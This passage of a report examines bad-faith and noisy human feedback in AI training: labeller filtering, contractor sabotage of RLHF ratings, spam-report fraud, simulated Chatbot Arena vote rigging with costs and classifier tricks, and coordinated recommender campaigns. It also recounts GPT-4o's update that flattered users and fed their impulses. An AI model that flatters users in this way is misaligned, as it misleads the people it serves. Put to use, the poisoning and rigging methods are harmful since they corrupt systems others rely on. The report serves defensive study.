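In other experiments, people chose on their own to give a system different feedback. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither player gets anything if the other refuses. According to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news item from Washington University in St. Louis, each of the five experiments had about 200 to 300 participants, who played for between $1 and $6.

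Participants who believed their choices would train an AI insisted on a fair share more often, even when this cost them money. They continued to do so after the researchers told them their choices no longer trained anything, as WashU also reports. A filter that compared their choices with their earlier behaviour might have flagged them, although they were giving up money to teach the system something they believed in.

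Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, found more self-interested behaviour. They gave 750 people a music player and told them different things about how it learned. Those told that it mainly used "likes" and "dislikes" clicked these buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it mainly used listening time. People also behaved differently if they expected personal recommendations at the end.

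Extra clicks may be honest, but nearly half the participants said they also tried to steer the recommendations on the services they normally use, and some ignored things they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones. Although this fits the definition of bad faith, these users want better recommendations, and a system that ignored the signal would serve them worse.

None of these people wanted to damage a model. Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment in which they asked or paid people to add false labels to training data and then measured how many a system caught. The detection rates for deliberate sabotage therefore come from simulated users.

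### Dropping inconsistent labellers

If disagreement with other people is a poor sign of bad faith, a system could look for people who contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested the effect of this on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be for a chatbot to answer various prompts. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each person and theme

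*inconsistency* = *variance of the ratings within the theme* / *variance expected in a random selection of the same person's ratings*

A value of 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within the theme as overall, and a value well below 1 means they rate prompts on the same theme similarly.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harmfulness on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points higher on average, so the filter made the group stricter.

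The detailed results suggest a smaller effect. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters at a time and compared their majority verdicts with those from the full pool. Drawing only from the consistent half reversed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half reversed 11. Together these are about 18.6% of 150 prompts, so the headline figure may combine both comparisons. If so, dropping the inconsistent half reversed only about 11% of verdicts. Some of these were probably close calls that removing a random half of the raters would also have reversed.

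#### Noise removed

There is good evidence that some of the discarded ratings were noise rather than stable opinions. PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts, and each pair made the same request in different words. In 17% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. In PRISM, another dataset of ratings, one person scored the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

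Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. They classified 44 cases in PRISM in which someone gave clearly different scores to identical exchanges. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. Four cases looked like mistakes or confusion about the task, and one looked like a genuine but unsettled opinion. These classifications are the researchers' interpretations, and none of the categories requires bad faith.

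#### Honest judgements removed

The filter used the variation in a rater's scores within a theme rather than these repeated or reworded questions, and a careful rater can have good reasons to score prompts in the same theme differently. Suppose a theme contains five prompts that range from a request for safety advice to a request for instructions for hurting someone. One rater gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and does much the same in every other theme. Another gives all five 85 and rates other themes lower. The first rater's inconsistency is about 1 and the second's is 0, though the first may have read more closely.

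The filter could also remove a sincere minority. Inconsistent raters tended to find prompts less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average rating. If more permissive people judge each prompt on its details, while stricter people object to the whole subject, the filter removes one side of a real disagreement. The data do not show how much of the shift came from this and how much from noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filter would produce a better model.

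The raters' average inconsistency varied continuously rather than dividing them into a reliable group and an unreliable one. Age, sex, politics and other traits predicted almost none of this variation. In the researchers' statistical model, differences between people accounted for only about 11% of the variance that those traits left unexplained, compared with about 51% for differences between themes. A single reputation score per person would therefore miss most of what makes these ratings inconsistent.

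Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of the items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, five people each label 2,000 items at $0.50 per label, and 5% repetition adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Repeated items measure contradiction much more directly than variation within a theme does. A dissenter with a stable opinion passes this check, but so would a saboteur who tells the same lie both times. The researchers also suggest an "unsure" button, so that people without an opinion don't have to invent one.

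### When a deviating label is a fault

All these filters require some standard for a good label. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the standard depends on what the labeller is there to provide. Under the extension model, labellers apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to judge. Under the evidence model, they supply information about facts or public opinion. Under the authority model, they help decide how the system should behave, like members of a small legislature.

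Suppose one rater marks a joke about religion as harmful and nine others do not. The same label then calls for different treatment:

| What the labeller provides | Is the lone label a fault? | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| The designers' judgement | Yes, if the designers would allow the joke | Compare with the designers' own labels |
| Evidence about a fact | Possibly, if the others are competent to judge | Compare with other labellers |
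| Evidence about public opinion | No, it shows that some people object | Check that the labellers represent the public |
| A share in the decision | No, it is a vote | Check that the selection was random or representative |

Coyne finds that labellers play different roles in well-known projects. OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning InstructGPT, an early model built with RLHF, to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Such screening makes sense under the extension model, but it would ruin a survey of public opinion. Researchers at Anthropic let their workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not remove people for disagreeing, though they banned a few for very poor work.

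Many projects never tell labellers which role they have. InstructGPT's labellers had to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but the instructions didn't make clear whose idea of harm to apply. One honest labeller might follow what they take to be company policy while another follows their own conscience, and they would then disagree because they are answering different questions. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why labellers in such projects often agree so little. Clearer instructions would reduce this kind of disagreement without removing any labellers.

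A labeller's role can change from one label to the next. A student in the Trento trial who reports being at the university at ten o'clock is giving evidence about a fact that GPS can check, but only the student can decide whether a rented room counts as "home".

Coyne's distinction also affects how much harm a false alarm does. A company that only wants its own policy applied can correct a sincere label without accusing anyone of bad faith, and loses little except the labeller's time. If the labels are supposed to represent the public, removing a sincere dissenter makes the result less accurate, however odd the dissenter's opinion. It is then safe to remove only people who show signs of not having done the task, such as impossibly fast answers or copied explanations. Checking for these signs can catch spammers, but not saboteurs who read every item carefully and then label it dishonestly.

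## Records of deployed systems and the rules that apply to them

### Contractors who had AI do their work

Companies that hire people to train chatbots already look for signs that someone has skipped the task. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reports that several contractors lost their jobs for this reason. Their projects, which can involve more than ten thousand contractors, have people rate and criticise ChatGPT's responses.

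An internal document tells the reviewers who check this work to judge the overall pattern rather than any single clue that a contractor used AI. Typical clues are repetitive wording, punctuation common in AI text and very fast work. The document prohibits reviewers from using AI-detection software, which it calls unreliable, and from telling contractors why they are suspected, since that would make AI use easier to hide. This secrecy also makes it harder for an honest contractor with a repetitive style to answer the accusation.

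In one case the bad faith is clear, because the contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a dismissal letter. They wanted to get through work they disliked, which makes them a spammer rather than a saboteur. In the other cases, the evidence is the employer's judgement. Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, says it removes anyone from a project once it confirms they used AI. According to Futurism, it also makes contractors install time-tracking software.

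Cox interviewed another contractor, whom none of these checks would easily catch. The contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, sometimes chose the worst response on purpose to sabotage the training and otherwise chose at random without paying attention. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating responses too. First-hand admissions of sabotage are rare, though this one comes from a single anonymous source.

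### Tay

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 for Americans aged 18 to 24. Tay is the best-known case of users turning a system against its makers, but it is weak evidence about labels because users sent it messages and had no button for marking a reply as good or bad.

The AI Incident Database reproduces Microsoft's account of its chatbot Tay. Microsoft had built filters, studied how different groups of users behaved and stress-tested the chatbot. Within 24 hours of the launch, a group of users exploited a vulnerability, and Tay began to post offensive messages. Microsoft called this a coordinated attack, took Tay offline and said it would bring the chatbot back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent.

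The attackers' coordination makes an innocent explanation unlikely. But Microsoft did not explain the vulnerability, so its account does not show whether the attackers changed what Tay had learned or only got it to repeat their words. Filtering the training data would help only in the first case.

### What BlenderBot 3's users sent

Meta published much more about BlenderBot 3, which it opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Users controlled both the messages they sent and their votes on the chatbot's replies. After a thumbs-down, they could give a reason, such as "off topic" or "inappropriate".

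In the sample that Ju and colleagues studied, paid workers judged 31% of users' messages to be of poor quality. The workers found 42% of these, or about 13% of all messages, rude or inappropriate. To test the filters from SafetyMix, Ju and colleagues had workers label 527 messages from 81 conversations. A filter that took into account a user's other messages identified the poor ones more accurately than one that judged each message alone. But the workers labelled only whether each message was a good response, so a confused user's message could be marked poor as easily as a malicious user's. The test also did not involve users' votes.

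Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, examined the votes. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they describe as relatively arbitrary. About 60,000 of 228,000 conversations were adversarial by this definition. Paid workers then rated a sample of the chatbot's messages without relying on the users' votes. The table gives the share the workers considered good.

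| User's verdict on the chatbot's message | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No vote | 85% | 77% |
| Thumbs-up | 92% | 81% |
| "Inappropriate" | 44% | 50% |
| "Off topic" | 39% | 36% |
| "Nonsensical" | 54% | 48% |

In the adversarial conversations, the messages people liked were slightly better than the rest, and the messages they disliked were much worse. If most of these people had voted in bad faith, the liked messages should have been worse than the rest. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of this feedback was probably genuine, though a small group could still have lied without reversing the averages. Someone who insults a chatbot may still label its answers honestly, so a provider that discarded every rude user's votes would lose useful data.

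Meta then used the votes to train a reward model that predicts whether a response is good. Trained on all 94,428 votes, the model was right 80.7% of the time. Accuracy rose slightly, to 82.0%, after Meta removed users who disagreed with the model's predictions too often. The removed users may have been careless or had unusual tastes. A model trained on only 22,928 labels from paid workers reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered votes raised this to 89.2%. The comparison favours the paid workers, because the test counted an answer as correct if three of them agreed on it.

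For the next version, BlenderBot 3x, Meta combined users' votes with the paid labels and existing safety data. Human evaluators rated 94.4% of its responses as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. In experiments with a smaller model, training directly on users' votes had brought no significant improvement. Meta also used labelled messages from the deployment, including hostile conversations, to retrain the classifier that blocks unsafe responses, and its F1 score on deployment messages rose from 0.51 to 0.98.

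### Mass "not spam" reports

E-mail providers have recorded bad-faith labelling on a much larger scale, by people who stood to make money from it. According to Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen in *The War Against Spam*, Google's early spam filter kept a reputation score for each sender, based partly on how often users clicked "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". The filter immediately classified mail from senders with very low scores as spam.

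Honest reports were scarce because many users seldom clicked either button. A large number also hardly ever opened their spam folder, so few people would correct the filter when it wrongly blocked a message. A spammer's "not spam" reports therefore had few honest reports to compete with. Taylor and colleagues add that spammers created thousands of accounts by getting other people to solve the CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out automated programs.

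*Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010) describes a lawsuit over this kind of manipulation at Hotmail, Microsoft's e-mail service. Microsoft alleged that the defendants had opened millions of accounts and hired people to mark their spam as legitimate mail. Virus Bulletin (2010) reports that an associate of the main defendant denied that the messages were spam because many users had moved them out of their junk folders. If Microsoft's allegation was true, this defence relied on the same false labels that had been used to mislead the filter.

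These were claims in a lawsuit, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason to pay people to make such reports. Microsoft went to court and said its filter was still blocking spam from the scheme. Scarrow mentions no change to how the filter weighed reports.

Spammers can also take over existing accounts. In *Spam or ham?* (2011), Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues studied four months of votes at a large e-mail provider, where automated programs used hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. A hijacked account may have years of honest votes, so a reputation score based on its whole history would be high at first. The researchers instead used clustering to find groups of similar accounts. They found 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false positive rate of 0.17%, and report that the method was nearly ten times as effective as earlier clustering methods.

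Here the intent belongs to whoever controls the accounts, and the owners may not know about it. Even a low error rate can affect many honest users. If 0.17% is the share of honest accounts that the method flags, a provider with 100 million such accounts would wrongly flag 170,000. Asking these users to secure their accounts would do much less harm than closing the accounts.

Similar attacks continued at Gmail, where Bursztein counted four campaigns in 2017 and 2018. He also describes how users of the message board 4chan tried to lower the ranking of CNN's app in 2017 by leaving thousands of one-star ratings. They controlled only the ratings. A group decision to lower the ranking is good evidence of a shared purpose, although some participants may sincerely have disliked the app.

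### Votes on a chatbot leaderboard

The website Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then reveals the names and updates the ranking, using the same formula for paired choices that is used in RLHF. Developers value a high rank, so someone may want to promote one model or demote a rival.

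*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated such an attack using records of about 1.7 million real votes. The attacker first has to find out which model wrote a response. Asking "Who are you?" usually reveals the model's family, but the site discards votes on responses that mention a model's name. A simple classifier that counts the words in each response worked better. With well-chosen prompts, it recognised most of the target models more than 95% of the time, and building it cost about $440.

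The attacker then votes whenever the target appears, and otherwise abstains. The table shows some of the simulated changes in rank.

| Model | Change in rank | Votes needed | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4th to 5th | 163 | 10,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA 13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

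With about 130 models on the site and two in each comparison, a given model appears roughly once in 65 prompts. The attacker therefore leaves a much longer trail of prompts than of votes, which gives the site a reason to limit both. The study estimates the cost of an attack as

*accounts* × *price per account* + *actions* × *price per action* + *cost of the classifier*

where an action is a prompt or a vote. If the site allowed 100 prompts per account, moving Gemini to first place would take 450 accounts. Requiring a login tied to a phone number or an existing e-mail address would make each account more expensive. Rejecting repeated prompts would force the attacker to build a new classifier for every prompt, at about $2.20 each, or $99,000 for 45,000 prompts. But a developer promoting its own model could avoid this cost by hiding a recognisable pattern in the model's text.

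The study also tested a way to detect attackers from their votes. It calculates how likely an honest user would be to vote as a given user did, and flags the user if fewer than 1% of simulated honest users have votes that unusual. Even with a perfect model of honest users, it would wrongly flag about 1% of them. The test could catch attackers who voted at random in comparisons that didn't include the target, but not those who followed the public ranking.

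To expose attackers, the site could add a little noise to its published scores, so that anyone copying the ranking would also copy its errors. More noise made attackers easier to catch but made the ranking less accurate for honest readers.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested an attacker who also votes in comparisons that don't include the target, the model being promoted. Votes against a rival lower the rival's score, which can lift the target above it. Even after the researchers filtered out votes that conflicted with the models' usual win rates, this strategy could still move the target up by more than six places.

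These results come from simulations. Chatbot Arena knew of no real attempt to manipulate its ranking when the first of the two papers appeared in January 2025, though it could have missed one. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) reports that researchers sent 100 automated queries to the live site on October 13, 2024 and got a vote past two systems meant to block bots. They were testing the defences, so their vote does not show how often real attackers try. Chatbot Arena already limited how much each user could do and looked for malicious users. After researchers warned it in August 2024, it began to add logins and another CAPTCHA system.

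### Users who coordinate to steer a recommender

Some groups coordinate their feedback openly and believe they are improving the system. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples, such as people sharing screenshots of harmful posts instead of interacting with the originals, so that their interest does not lead the recommender to spread the posts further. Earlier research on music recommendations found that fans who controlled as little as 0.01% of the training data could make a little-known artist much more visible by reordering their playlists.

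One argument for coordinated action by users is that individuals have little control. Buttons such as "Not Interested" are often hard to find, and people can't tell what effect they have. Coordination lets users influence a system that otherwise responds only to its owner and to whatever attracts the most attention. It can also be done in good faith. If a thousand people agree to flag videos that each of them doesn't want to see, every label is honest. The labels become dishonest if people flag videos they like, or have no opinion about, to help the campaign.

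The case against is that other users bear the consequences without having agreed to them. De Toni and colleagues examined this with data from Kuaishou, a large Chinese video platform. They simulated a recommender that uses "Not Interested" clicks to limit how much unwanted content people see. It predicts the risk that a user will reject each video, and hides videos above a certain risk. To choose this limit, it checks past data from *Q* users and requires that

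(*Q* / (*Q* + 1)) × *average share of unwanted videos* + 1 / (*Q* + 1) ≤ *α*

where *α* is the highest share the platform will tolerate. With 999 users and an *α* of 2%, the average share can be at most 1.9%. Suppose that ten of these users flag everything they see. They alone contribute one percentage point, so the filter has to become strict enough to reduce the share among the other 989 users to about 0.9%. It still keeps its promise about unwanted content, but it also hides more videos that people would have enjoyed.

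In the simulations, 40 coordinated users, about 1% of the total, reduced the quality of other people's recommendations by up to 20%, as measured by nDCG, which is higher when the most relevant items are nearer the top of the list. The attackers needed to flag no more than 1% of the videos they saw. They had so much influence because honest users flagged only about 0.002%. If 1% of users flag 1% of their videos, the overall flagging rate rises about sixfold.

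The group could not use its reports to hide a particular type of content, because the limit on risk applies to all videos. This weakens the fear of censorship, but the campaign still made everyone's recommendations worse while missing its target. However, the simulations recalculated only the limit and left the underlying recommender unchanged. If a platform also retrained its predictions on the reports, the group might have more control over what disappears.

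De Toni and colleagues proposed setting a separate limit for each user and found that this reduced the damage to other people. Separate limits also take away the influence of well-intentioned groups. People who want the platform to recommend less hate speech to everybody would affect only their own feeds.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

Honest votes can also make a model worse. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users too much and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

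Users controlled only their votes. OpenAI's explanation is that people sometimes prefer agreeable responses, and it does not suggest that anyone voted in bad faith. The votes were only one of several possible causes, since OpenAI had changed how the model used memory and recent data at the same time. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

A filter for dishonest voters would not have helped, because sincere users liked the flattery. The same preference affected one of the checks before release, in which OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. This test was too similar to the votes used in training to serve as an independent check. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users' reactions.

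By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with GPT‑4o. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for flattery before each release, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even if users liked the model, and to try some updates on volunteers first.

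### Safeguards around each update

Developers can limit the harm from bad labels without knowing who lied. They first have to decide how long to wait before acting on users' labels. Chatbot providers can inspect votes before training on them, but e-mail providers can't always wait that long. According to Taylor and colleagues, the content and sources of a spam campaign can change hourly, so a filter has to respond quickly to a small number of reports. An e-mail provider could let reports change a sender's reputation immediately, because that change is easy to reverse, but review the reports before using them to retrain a model.

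Bursztein recommends that no small group of users or internet addresses should supply a large part of the training data. Besides a fixed cap on reports, he suggests giving each successive report from a user less weight. For example, if a user's first report counts as 1, the second as 1/2 and the third as 1/3, then 100 reports count as about five. Every additional report then has some weight, unlike under a fixed cap, but both methods depend on account checks.

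Reports can also harm the people accused in them. Bursztein therefore advises against penalising anyone automatically because of reports. He would first check whether the reports are authentic and combine them with other evidence. He also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from fake votes must have bought them, because attackers sometimes promote innocent people's content to disguise their activity or to get those people punished.

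Before releasing a retrained filter, a provider can run it on live mail alongside the old one, which still decides what users see. Bursztein calls this a dark launch. The provider can then examine the messages on which the filters differ. Counting them is not enough, because a change in verdict on only 0.1% of mail could be harmless or could let through all mail from one spammer. Bursztein also recommends a fixed test of known attacks and normal messages that every new version must pass. Like the tests of language models described earlier, this protects only against problems that someone thought to include.

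If these checks fail, the provider needs an earlier version to return to. OpenAI's rollback shows that even a very large service can do this within days, but many people had already used the faulty model by then. Restoring the old model does not remove the votes that contributed to the problem. A provider that retrains on the same votes with the same weight could repeat the mistake, so it has to correct the data or change how it uses them.

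### What the law and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers deliberate poisoning and harmful feedback loops in high-risk AI systems, such as those that help to select job applicants or decide who gets credit. These systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data. The wording leaves some doubt about whether a registered user who lies through the ordinary feedback button counts as an unauthorised third party, since the provider has authorised that person to give feedback.

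The rule on feedback loops applies whether or not users act in bad faith. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, its developers must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. For instance, a recruitment tool might learn from which applicants employers choose to interview. If employers mostly look at the top of the tool's list, their choices will seem to confirm its ranking, even if every employer is acting honestly.

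Article 15 does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An ordinary junk filter or a general chatbot would not usually count as high-risk.

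Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, already covers some manipulation of recommenders. De Toni and colleagues note that it requires very large online platforms to assess the risks from intentional manipulation of their services, including coordinated or automated activity. They argue that a platform should examine how groups might misuse a "Not Interested" button before relying on it for safety.

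In the United States, NIST's classification of attacks provides a common vocabulary but has no legal force. It names the kinds of poisoning described earlier: availability poisoning, which attacks the whole model; targeted poisoning, which affects a few chosen cases; backdoor poisoning, which plants hidden triggers; and clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker does not control the labels. A contractor who keeps choosing the worst response is attempting availability poisoning, while a spammer who wants the filter to accept their own mail is closer to the targeted kind. The scheme covers only attacks, so it has no category for votes like those that made ChatGPT too flattering.
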